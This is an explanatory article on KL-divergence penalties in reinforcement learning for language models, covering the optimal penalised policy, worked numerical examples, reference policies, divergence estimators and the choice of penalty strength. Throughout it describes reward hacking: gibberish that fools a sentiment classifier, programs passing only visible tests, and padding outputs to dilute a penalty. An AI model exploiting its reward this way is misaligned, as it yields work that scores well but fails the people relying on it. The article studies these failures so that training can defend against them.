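# KL-divergence penalties against reward exploitation in reinforcement learning, and how an added penalty can itself be exploited

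## Reward exploitation and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards outputs that score well. The score is nearly always an imperfect measure of what the designers want, and a system trained on it for long enough tends to find bad outputs that score highly. The usual defence in language model training is a KL penalty, which subtracts from the score a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and a trusted earlier version of itself. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the penalty grows as the model moves away from the earlier version. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that most training from human feedback still uses such a penalty as of 2026.

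### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text, and it writes a reply by drawing one token after another. The starting text is the prompt, x, and the reply is the output, y. The probability of the whole output, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here the model is the policy, and writing a particular output is the action.

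The score, or reward, usually comes from either a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a second neural network trained to predict human judgements. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the OpenAI study that set the pattern for later work, people picked the best of four possible continuations of a passage, and the reward model learned to give the chosen continuation a higher number than the others. A verifier is an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests for a program or a comparison with the known answer to a sum. Its reward is typically 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails.

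Training then repeats a short loop. The policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model or verifier scores them, and an update changes the policy's parameters. In the simplest version, for each sampled output the parameters move by an amount proportional to

r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x),

where the gradient ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction of change that makes that output more probable. Engineers usually subtract the average score from r first, so that outputs above the average become more likely and outputs below it less likely. Ziegler and colleagues used a more careful algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each step, and ran it over two million sampled outputs.

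The number r is the only part of this update that refers to the task. It is the proxy reward, the score that training optimises, whereas the true reward is what the designers want. The update favours a higher proxy reward even when the true reward stays the same or falls, and this result is called reward exploitation or reward hacking. It can happen with both reward models and verifiers. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) lists test suites that accept programs written to pass only the visible tests, and answer-checkers that reward a correct final answer reached by invalid reasoning. If training continues until the true reward falls while the proxy reward is still climbing, the run has reached overoptimisation.

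### What training without a penalty produced

Ziegler and colleagues reported a clear early case of reward exploitation. The policy had to continue short passages from books with 24 more tokens. The reward came from a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews to distinguish positive from negative, so the nominal task was to continue the story cheerfully. Without a penalty for departing from ordinary English, the trained policy responded to three unrelated passages with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier gave the policy's outputs a mean score of about +8 in log-odds, which corresponds to 99.97% confidence that the text is positive.

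The output is worthless as a continuation, and it is also always the same. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat these as separate problems in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If the objective is only expected reward, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or spreads it over several that tie for first, even when the reward is perfect. They call this distribution collapse. They accept that for some tasks, such as translation, one may want only the single best answer, though they think a full distribution has uses even there.

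Rewarding variety does not stop a policy from producing nonsense. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a policy with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping its outputs varied. It wrote different gibberish each time, though the phrase "Love this ride instantly tightly" recurred, and it reached the same mean score. The bonus gave the policy no reason to prefer English. Giving it one requires a standard for normal output, which the model from before reinforcement learning supplies.

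### KL divergence

That earlier model, frozen, is the reference policy, π_ref. For a given prompt, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

summed over all possible outputs. In words: take each output the policy might write, ask how many times more probable it has become than it was under the reference, take the logarithm, and average over the policy's own outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

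Suppose there are only two outputs, A and B, and the reference gives them 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that has moved to 0.5 and 0.5 has a divergence of

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.51 nats.

Swapping the two distributions in the same formula gives 0.37. KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, although Lambert notes that practitioners often call it "KL distance".

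The asymmetry matters more when the policy writes only one output. If the reference writes A 90% of the time and B 10%, a policy that always writes A has a divergence of only ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats, while one that always writes B has a divergence of ln(1/0.1), about 2.3 nats. KL(π‖π_ref) is an average over the policy's own outputs, so an output the policy never writes adds nothing, however common it is in the reference. The divergence is therefore large when the policy favours outputs that are unlikely under the reference, but keeping it small does not require the policy to retain everything the reference could do. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives the general rule: a policy that keeps one separate component of the reference intact and discards the rest has a divergence of minus the logarithm of that component's share. For a component with a share of one thousandth, the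 divergence is 6.9 nats.

The opposite order, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's outputs and becomes infinite if the policy gives any of them zero probability. It would better preserve the range of outputs, but it also holds the policy to habits that training may be meant to remove. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two orders on mathematical reasoning with a small model and found that KL(π‖π_ref) worked better, probably because the other order left the outputs too random.

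### The penalised objective

The penalised objective adds one term to expected reward:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

The penalty coefficient β is the amount of reward needed to offset one more nat of divergence. In practice, training works on single outputs, so Ziegler and colleagues replaced each output's reward with r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], whose average is the objective above.

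KL penalties predate modern chatbots. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from some default behaviour. Their default was a small recurrent network that had learned to write melodies from 30,000 songs, but 63% of its notes belonged to excessively repeated passages. They based a reward on rules from a composition textbook (stay in key, resolve large leaps, repeat motifs), but acknowledged that the rules were incomplete and that hand-made rewards often cannot be trusted. They therefore penalised the tuned network for diverging from the original. Excessive repetition fell to almost nothing. They also trained a network on the rules alone, and the original network assigned its notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what a random choice among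 the 38 available actions would get. Listeners preferred the tuned network's melodies to the original's. The listening test left out the network trained on the rules alone, so it does not show how much staying close to real songs contributed to that preference.

The negative KL divergence is the sum of the policy's entropy and the average log-probability that the reference gives to the policy's outputs. Ziegler and colleagues tested an entropy bonus alone in the sentiment experiment, and it gave varied gibberish. Jaques and colleagues tested the log-probability term alone, rewarding notes for being likely under the original network without rewarding variety. With only this term, the best policy is deterministic, always making the same choice in the same situation, and Jaques and colleagues had to add randomness back when they generated melodies.

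In their second experiment, which generated drug-like molecules written as strings of characters, the model did exploit the reward. The reward combined chemical validity with scores for solubility, ease of synthesis and likeness to known drugs. The model could raise it by repeatedly writing the trivial molecule "N", or by writing a long chain "CCCCC…", which gets an unrealistically high solubility score. Jaques and colleagues blocked both with hand-written penalties for strings shorter than any in the training data and for carbon runs longer than any in it. The tuned model still favoured simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its average drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42 while the solubility score doubled. Carbon was common in the training data, as they point out, so carbon-heavy strings stayed close to the reference.

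Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to large pretrained language models and gave two reasons for it that later work repeats. The first is that a reward model learns from a particular set of outputs, mostly written by the original model, so there is no reason to trust its scores on text unlike them. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, where the scores are meaningful. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the same reason and adds that the penalty helps prevent the policy from collapsing. The second reason is that the penalty keeps the text fluent. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so in that experiment the penalty was part of the definition of the task.

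A bug in the same project flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy was trained to produce the lowest-rated text while still staying close to natural language. The instructions had told human raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. The team slept through the run and woke to a model that wrote only such text, in good English, whatever the prompt. Staying close to the reference model kept the text readable but did not prevent the explicit content.

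The first reason is somewhat weaker with a verifier, since a unit test is not learned from data and does not become unreliable on unfamiliar text in the same way. Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* says the penalty now plays a smaller part because verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation, and notes that several recent recipes for reasoning models and agents set β to zero. This argument is sound but incomplete, because a verifier can still accept wrong answers, and that fault is the same near the reference model as far from it.

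### The policy that the penalty aims at

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and most of what one can say about the penalty in theory follows from it. For each prompt, the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs and only makes the probabilities add up to one. Take the reference, multiply each output's probability by exp(r/β), and rescale.

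Ziegler and colleagues stated this formula without proof. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, supplied a short one, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has it in its most compact form. Write both terms of the objective as one sum:

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = −β · Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β))].

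The expression at the bottom of the fraction is Z · π*(y), by the definition of π*. Substituting it and taking Z outside the sum gives

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) = −β · KL(π‖π*) + β · log Z.

The last term does not depend on the policy. The term before it is never positive, and it is zero exactly when π = π*. So π* is the unique best policy, and maximising penalised reward means moving the policy as close as possible to this fixed target in KL divergence.

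Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, a belief about what a good output looks like before any evidence. The factor exp(r/β) is the likelihood, the weight of evidence the reward provides, and π* is the posterior. In one of their examples, r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, so π* is the reference distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. A smaller β gives the same evidence more weight. At β = 0.5, for example, the likelihood is squared, which counts the evidence twice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty makes the update modest, while under a very weak one the reward is treated as conclusive evidence.

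This reading explains why penalised models stay fluent and varied, since a posterior inherits the shape of its prior. But it offers no protection against a false likelihood. If a reward model gives gibberish a score of 8, the posterior will reflect that score. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are proxies which a policy can exploit, and their framework correctly locates the fault by distinguishing the choice of a bad target from a failure to reach a good one. When an exploit has a large share of the probability in π*, the target itself is bad, and a better optimiser makes the outcome worse.

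In π*, the factor exp(r/β) depends on an output only through its reward, so two outputs with equal rewards keep the odds they had under the reference, at every value of β. This matters for verifiers because a program that passes the tests by a trick earns the same reward as one that passes honestly. If the reference model produces nine honest passes for every pass by a trick, the ratio at the optimum is still nine to one, whether the penalty is strong or weak. Li and colleagues use this as a baseline for studying real training, which takes gradient steps on parameters that all prompts share, often with little or no KL term. In a toy multiplication task, wrong answers began as 13% of the answers the verifier accepted. Training cut that share to 2.5% when the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one prompt in 64. When it accepted the same wrong answer on every prompt, the share after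 training averaged 16%, with wide variation between runs. Actual runs can therefore end with a larger or smaller share of wrong answers than the formula predicts for an ideal optimiser.

### A worked example with three outputs

Reward models, unlike most verifiers, can give an exploit a far higher score than any legitimate output. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs. The ordinary one has probability 0.9 under the reference and a reward of 1. An excellent one has probability 0.0999 and a reward of 2. The third is an exploit with probability 0.0001, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10. Putting these numbers into the formula for π* gives the shares below. The last column assumes that the exploit's true reward is 0 and that the other two rewards are correct.

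| β | Ordinary | Excellent | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, no training | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 84% | 15% | 0.8% | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| 1.25 | 72% | 18% | 11% | 2.14 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 45% | 14% | 41% | 4.82 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 4% | 86% | 8.78 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 99.98% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

At β = 2 the penalty keeps the exploit rare. At β = 1 the exploit makes up two outputs in five, and at β = 0.5 it makes up nearly all of them. The exploit and the ordinary output are equally likely when 0.0001 · exp(10/β) equals 0.9 · exp(1/β), at β = 9/ln(9000), or about 0.99. The change is abrupt because β is in the denominator of an exponent. The odds of the exploit against the ordinary output rise by a factor of 90 between β = 2 and β = 1, and by a factor of about 8,000 between β = 1 and β = 0.5.

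A rough comparison of penalty and reward gives nearly the same threshold. Moving all probability onto the exploit adds −ln(0.0001), or 9.2 nats, of KL divergence and about 9 units of reward. The move therefore increases the penalized reward only when the penalty is below about one unit of reward per nat. Because the penalty for any given output is limited, a large enough error in the reward will outweigh it.

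The exploit's rarity helps less than one might expect. Make it a hundred times rarer, one in a million, and the point where it matches the ordinary output moves only from β = 0.99 to 0.66, because rarity enters through a logarithm while the reward enters directly. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a study of how training narrows a model's range of strategies, gives a general version. Let an option have reference probability p and a reward at least Δ above every rival. It takes at least a share 1 − ε of the optimal policy once

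Δ/β ≥ ln [(1 − p)(1 − ε) / (p · ε)].

For the exploit here, Δ is 8, and the condition guarantees it 99% of all outputs at any β below about 0.58.

The excellent output's share of the probability never exceeds 18%. It overtakes the ordinary output only below β = 0.45, where the exploit already has more than 99.99% of the probability. The best true reward at any β is about 1.15, slightly above the untrained reference's 1.10. Weakening the penalty to get more of the excellent output therefore makes the exploit dominant first, while the mean proxy reward, which is the number a training run displays, keeps improving as β falls.

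Some rewards produce a more gradual change. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) analyses a case where outputs are points in a continuous space, the reference is a set of bell-shaped clusters, and the reward falls with the square of the distance from a target. As β falls, the centre of each cluster moves smoothly towards the target. It is halfway there when β, measured in units of the reward's weight, equals twice the cluster's variance, so wide clusters reach this point at a higher β than narrow ones. A designer would see this drift begin. The dangerous case is the one in the table, where a rare output has an isolated and very large error in its reward.

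The numbers also depend on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as halving β, so a coefficient that was safe with one reward model may be unsafe with another. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference's outputs, which removes the difference in units. But rescaling doesn't show how large a reward the model would give to an exploit that the reference almost never writes. The threshold depends on the exploit's reference probability and its mistaken reward, and nobody knows either before the run finds the exploit.

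## Choosing the reference policy and estimating the divergence

The formula for the best policy assumes a fixed reference and an exactly known divergence. In practice, an engineer has to choose the reference and can only estimate the divergence. Several common ways of coding the estimate do not optimise the penalised objective.

### The starting model or a recent copy

The default reference is the starting model, but there is less reason to stay close to it when it is a raw pretrained model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a paper on long training runs for reasoning tasks, notes that several teams dropped the penalty because models naturally move far from their starting point as they learn to reason at length. According to the paper, that argument often applies to models without supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). For models that had been fine-tuned this way, the penalty still helped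 keep training stable and outputs varied.

A fixed reference can hold back a long training run. In *Scaling Up RL*, the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and the updates shrank. *Scaling Up RL* therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the policy and restarted the optimiser. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) instead uses a moving average of the policy, so the reference changes gradually.

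Resetting the reference to the current policy weakens the penalty even if β stays the same. Suppose training reaches the optimum before each reset. Each round then multiplies the reference by exp(r/β), so after i rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(i · r/β), where π_ref is the original reference. A single round with the original reference and a coefficient of β/i would give the same policy. In the earlier example with three outputs, a β of 2 held the exploit's probability to 0.8% after one round. It would rise to 41% after two rounds and 99.98% after four.

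*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used this equivalence to compare resets with lowering β on the matching schedule. Lowering β worked better than keeping it fixed, but resets worked better than either. The paper attributes this to the penalty holding the policy near the region that had proved good in the previous round, and also links resets to flatter optima. The equivalence is only a guide, because real runs stop short of the optimum. Once resets begin, no term in the objective limits the total distance from the original model, so an engineer who uses them should keep the original to measure against.

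### References fitted to demonstrations

In robotics, engineers often have no pretrained model to start from, so they fit a reference policy to recordings of an expert doing the task. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that the usual way of fitting one can make learning slow or impossible.

The usual reference is a neural network that takes the robot's current state and outputs a bell-shaped distribution over actions, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Fitting adjusts the network to make the expert's actions as probable as possible. In states the expert never visited, σ₀ should be large, because the network has no evidence about what to do there. Rudner and colleagues found that σ₀ collapsed towards zero in those states and kept shrinking as fitting went on, which made the reference more certain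 there than in states the expert had visited.

For a policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence in one state is

ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − ½.

If a Gaussian policy has standard deviation σ = 0.1 and its mean differs from the reference's by 0.2, the divergence is 2 nats when the reference's standard deviation σ₀ is 0.1. When σ₀ is 0.01, the divergence is about 247 nats and the pull on the policy's mean is a hundred times stronger. The penalty then overwhelms the reward and pulls the policy towards an action that the reference network had little basis for predicting. To confirm this, Rudner and colleagues took a reference whose mean actions achieved 60% of the best possible performance and changed only its variance, from 0.01 down to 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and returns stagnated or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused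 arithmetic overflow.

Setting a minimum variance does not solve the problem, because it limits the strength of the pull but the pull is still towards a bad action. The neural-network references in their experiments already had a minimum of about 0.01. Averaging several networks did not fully prevent the collapse either. Their remedy was a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from the similarity between a new state and the recorded ones, so that its variance grows with distance from the data. The clearest test used a simulated hand opening a door. The references all had the same mean actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time, and differed only in variance. Policies trained against neural-network variances reached at most 20% success and later got worse, while those trained against the Gaussian process variance reached nearly 100%.

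The added computation time grows with the amount of recorded data. On a simulated running robot, one epoch of training took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 data points, and 47 seconds instead of 12 with 15,000.

In the door task the reward was for completing the task, so giving the policy freedom in states far from the demonstrations did no harm. With a proxy reward that freedom might do harm, because a reference with a wide distribution in unfamiliar states hardly favours one action over another there and would do little to stop an exploit. Very simple behaviour can also incur only a small KL penalty when the reference is an uncertain imitator.

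### Estimating the divergence from samples

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different outputs of 1,000 tokens, so the sum over outputs in the definition of KL divergence is too large to compute. But the divergence is an average over the policy's own outputs, so it can be estimated from a sample of them. Lambert gives a few lines of code that generate text from the policy, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens under the policy and under the reference, and subtract the reference total from the policy total.

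That difference is the sum of an estimate called K1 over the tokens. The main alternative, K3, comes from Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. For a single token, with ρ = π_ref/π,

K1 = log(π/π_ref) = −log ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

The table gives the values of both at one position in a text, for two cases. In the first, the policy has two possible tokens and is close to the reference. In the second, it has three possible tokens and has almost stopped using a token that the reference picks 30% of the time.

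| Case | Token | π | π_ref | ρ | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | −0.182 | 0.018 |
| Close | B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.023 |
| Far | A | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.405 | 0.072 |
| Far | B | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.262 | 0.032 |
| Far | C | 0.01 | 0.30 | 30 | −3.401 | 25.599 |

An estimate is unbiased if its average over many samples equals the true value, and its variance measures how widely single samples scatter around that average. K1 and K3 are both unbiased. When the rows are weighted by π, each estimate averages to the true divergence, which is 0.020 nats in the close case and 0.312 nats in the far one. The averages are equal because K3 is K1 plus ρ − 1, where ρ = π_ref/π, and ρ − 1 averages to zero. This follows because the sum of π · (π_ref/π) is the sum of π_ref, which is one.

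In the close case K3 is far better. Its standard deviation is 0.003 against 0.20 for K1, so K1 would need about 5,500 samples to match the precision of one K3 sample. K3 is also never negative, whereas K1 is negative for any token that the policy gives a lower probability than the reference does. A policy can sometimes collect these negative estimates as reward. In the far case K1 is better, with a standard deviation of 0.38 against 2.5 for K3. Token C appears once in a hundred samples, and in a batch without it K3 averages 0.06, a fifth of the true value.

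*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where K3 has infinite variance, constructed by sampling from a narrow bell curve and measuring its divergence from a wide one. The true divergence was 1.134. In four runs of 10,000 samples each, K1 averaged between 1.126 and 1.135, while K3 averaged between 0.66 and 0.98. K3 therefore estimates the divergence well early in training, but its estimate can be far too low once the policy has stopped doing things the reference often does.

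Both estimates also depend on where the tokens came from. PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* states that K3 is unbiased only on tokens that the policy itself sampled. On other tokens it still gives a plausible positive number, but one that doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction. An engineer can break this condition without noticing, for instance by generating text with an older copy of the policy or by excluding improbable tokens during sampling.

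Amini, Vieira and Cotterell offer an estimate with lower variance in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*. At each position in a sampled text, it averages the log-ratio over all possible next tokens instead of using only the one the policy drew. The estimate remains unbiased and cannot be negative. It needs more memory because the code has to hold both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position, and Liu and colleagues consider full-vocabulary sums infeasible for large models.

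### Reward or loss

Training needs the gradient of the divergence, and a good estimate of a quantity can have a useless gradient. A change in the policy's parameters alters the average of an estimate K in two ways: it changes the value of K for each output, and it changes how often the policy writes each output. The full gradient has a term for each:

∇E[K] = E[∇K] + E[K · ∇log π(y)].

Some engineers subtract the KL estimate from the reward as a plain number, as Ziegler and colleagues did, which produces only the second term of the gradient. Others add it to the loss and differentiate it, which produces only the first term because automatic differentiation does not follow the sampling step. Tang and Munos, in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), pointed out that several open-source releases put the estimate in the loss and that this usually gives the wrong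 gradient.

K1 shows the problem most clearly. The reference is fixed, so the gradient of log π − log π_ref is just ∇log π, in which the reference does not appear. Its average is

Σ π · ∇log π = Σ ∇π = ∇Σ π = ∇1 = 0.

For K1, the first term averages to zero, so using K1 in the loss adds noise to the updates but, on average, no penalty. The second term is then the whole gradient, which is why K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient in expectation.

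The next table applies both placements to the two cases above. Each number is the expected gradient with respect to one token's logit, the raw score that the network turns into a probability. The policy underuses both tokens, so a correct penalty should produce negative gradients, which raise their logits.

| Estimate and placement | Close case, token A | Far case, token C |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | −0.101 | −0.037 |
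| K1 in reward | −0.101 | −0.037 |
| K1 in loss | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in reward | −0.001 | +0.253 |
| K3 in loss | −0.100 | −0.290 |

Including K3 in the reward has almost no effect when the policy is close to the reference, and it moves the policy further away when the two are far apart. K3 is positive for every token, so subtracting it from the reward penalizes the policy for writing token C, which it should write more often. C then becomes rarer, ρ rises and the next penalty is larger.

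When K3 is added to the loss, its gradient has the right sign whether the policy overuses or underuses an output, but the wrong size. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that scores each output against others written for the same prompt, usually applies K3 this way. For a single token, the expected gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref). Liu and colleagues compare the coefficients of ∇log π, which are −log ρ for the true penalty and 1 − ρ for K3 in the loss, where ρ = π_ref/π. The two are nearly equal when ρ is close to 1. When the policy heavily overuses an output, ρ approaches zero and −log ρ grows without limit, but 1 − ρ never exceeds 1.

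Exploits are outputs that the policy produces far more often than the reference policy does. If each output in the three-output example is a single token, the optimum under K3 in the loss is π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 2, the exploit makes up 78% of outputs, compared with 0.8% under the correct penalty, and β would have to be about 9 to bring it below 1%. K3 in the loss protects least against short exploits that are very unlikely under the reference policy, because the gap between the two penalties narrows when the improbability is spread over many tokens. For example, if twenty tokens share 9.2 nats equally, each has a ρ of 0.63, and the two multipliers are 0.46 and 0.37.

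### What happened in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset's 7,500 training questions with each combination of estimate and placement. A verifier supplied the reward, and β ranged from 0.05 to 1. These runs were on-policy, meaning every update used outputs from the current policy.

K1 in the loss made training unstable in both models. Where the run survived, as with Qwen at β = 0.05 and 0.1, it performed about as well as a run with no penalty, as the zero gradient predicts. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. K3 in the loss was biased but stable. K1 in the reward was also stable, and it beat K3 in the loss on every evaluation. For Qwen at β = 0.05, accuracy was 6.21% higher on mathematics and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which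 were outside the training domain. For Llama the gains were 15.94% and 3.65%. (These are relative gains; a rise from 50% to 53% correct would count as 6%.)

The four results fit the theory well, and so does a further test. Putting an estimate in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient, and K3 used this way also beat K3 in the loss alone. The reason for the gap in accuracy is less clear. Shah and colleagues measured the entropy of the policy and its divergence from the reference in the opposite order, and neither explained the gap. They also found that accuracy fell as β rose, so these experiments, which did not measure reward exploitation, show which penalty does least harm when the reward is reliable.

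Liu and colleagues obtained a somewhat different ranking. They favour K2, half the square of the log-ratio, placed in the loss. The gradient of K2 is log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π, so if one treats a whole output as a single action, K2 in the loss matches K1 in the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at β = 0.5 and averaged its scores on several mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
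| None | 19.0 |
| No penalty | 41.4 |
| K1 in loss | 41.8 |
| K2 in loss | 29.6 |
| K3 in loss | 31.4 |

K1 in the loss again behaved like no penalty. K2 kept the policy closer to the reference than K3 did and scored slightly lower, although K2 has the correct gradient. This contradicts Shah and colleagues less than it seems to, because K2 and K3 constrain the policy by different amounts at the same β, and this β was ten times the one behind the percentages above. A fairer comparison would adjust β until each run ended at the same measured divergence. When the code applies K2 token by token, it also leaves out how an early token changes the divergence of later ones, an effect that K1 in the reward includes.

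*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* describes a hybrid estimator that reports the value of K3 but uses the gradient of K2. Both the reported estimate and the update are unbiased as long as the samples are on-policy.

Large runs are often asynchronous, meaning one set of machines generates outputs while another updates the policy, so the outputs come from a slightly old copy. None of the four combinations then has an unbiased gradient. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with a β of only 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (higher levels let the generating copy lag further behind). Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss, but unstable with K1 in the loss, with K3 in the reward and with no penalty. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH at level 10, and K1 in the reward again had the better final scores.

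A small penalty may therefore be worth keeping for stability even where the verifier is sound. However, Lambert reports that in TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team settled on β = 0.

Liu and colleagues also correct for old samples by multiplying the KL term by the ratio of the output's current probability to its probability when the older copy wrote it. PPO automatically applies this correction, along with its limit on step size, to a penalty inside the reward. A penalty in the loss needs the correction added separately, and they say that implementations commonly leave it out.

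### Per token or per output

The theory in the previous section concerns the divergence of a whole output, which is the sum over its tokens. Many programs report the average per token instead. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 100 tokens and 10 nats over 1,000. If β is 0.1 and the penalty uses the total, the 1,000-token output loses 1 unit of reward, as much as a verifier gives for a correct answer.

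Averaging the divergence over tokens can also hide an exploit. If one token contributes 9.2 nats and the next 919 tokens of ordinary text contribute none, the average is 0.01 nats per token. If the code subtracts this average from the reward, the policy can reduce the penalty for the exploit by padding its output. Subtracting the total instead gives the policy some incentive to write less.

By default, some algorithms sum the KL penalty over tokens and others average it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the older arrangement, in which the reward model's score is applied at the last token and a penalty is applied at every token, so the total penalty is a sum. GRPO, as written in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), averages both the reward term and the penalty over the length of each output. The same β can therefore give the penalty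 a very different weight relative to the reward in the two methods.

GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation among the outputs for the same prompt. It does not divide a penalty in the loss, so the penalty's strength relative to the reward changes from prompt to prompt. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the outputs are correct, which halves the effective β, and 0.24 when one in sixteen is correct, which cuts it to about a quarter. Liu and colleagues advise subtracting the penalty from the reward before rescaling, which keeps the balance that β sets.

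*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends putting the KL penalty in the reward, using the K1 estimator, until software libraries correct the version of the penalty in the loss. It also recommends recording which estimator each run uses, where the penalty is placed and how the loss combines tokens, because the same recipe gives different results in different libraries.

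The total divergence and length of each output are worth logging, since the average alone does not show whether an output was long and harmless or short and strange. K1 is also worth logging alongside K3, because a persistent gap between their averages suggests that the batch is missing rare tokens or that the samples came from another policy. After a reset, the log should include the divergence from both the original model and the new reference. Lambert notes that a very large KL value usually means a bug or a broken model, and shows a healthy run with β = 0 in which the team still logged the divergence, which rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed.

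## Choosing the strength of the penalty

Even a correctly coded penalty can be too weak to stop an exploit, or so strong that the policy learns nothing. Published values of β range from 0.5 down to 0.0001, and several recent recipes set it to zero. Some of that spread comes from differences in reward scale and in how the code averages over tokens. The rest reflects disagreement about whether the penalty does more good than harm, which only measurements of the true reward can settle.

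### Fixing β or fixing the divergence

The simplest choice is a constant β. *REBEL* (2024), which introduces an algorithm that learns from differences in reward between outputs, used β = 0.05 on a summarisation task for its own method and four competing methods. However, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes diverged from the reference by quite different amounts, which made them hard to compare.

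For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

e = clip[(KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2]

β_new = β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

Here e is the relative error, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2. β rises when the policy has moved too far, which strengthens the penalty, and falls when the policy is closer than the target. In one sentiment experiment the target was 8 nats.

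This controller is slow because each update changes β by at most 2%, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates. The divergence starts at zero, so e stays at −0.2 and β keeps shrinking until the policy gets near the target. After 100 such updates, β is down to 13% of its initial value, and if the policy then overshoots, recovering that value takes at least another 100 updates. The original adaptive penalty in PPO was quicker because, according to Lambert, it doubled or halved β to keep the divergence near a target. Lambert also reports that practitioners have since gone back to a small constant penalty or none, and that TRL, a widely used training library, has deleted its controller.

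A hard budget makes the target a constraint, so training maximises the proxy reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ K. If the policy uses the whole budget, the solution is π* at the β that makes the divergence equal K. Budgets and coefficients therefore lead to the same family of policies, but they behave differently when the reward model is worse than the engineer expected.

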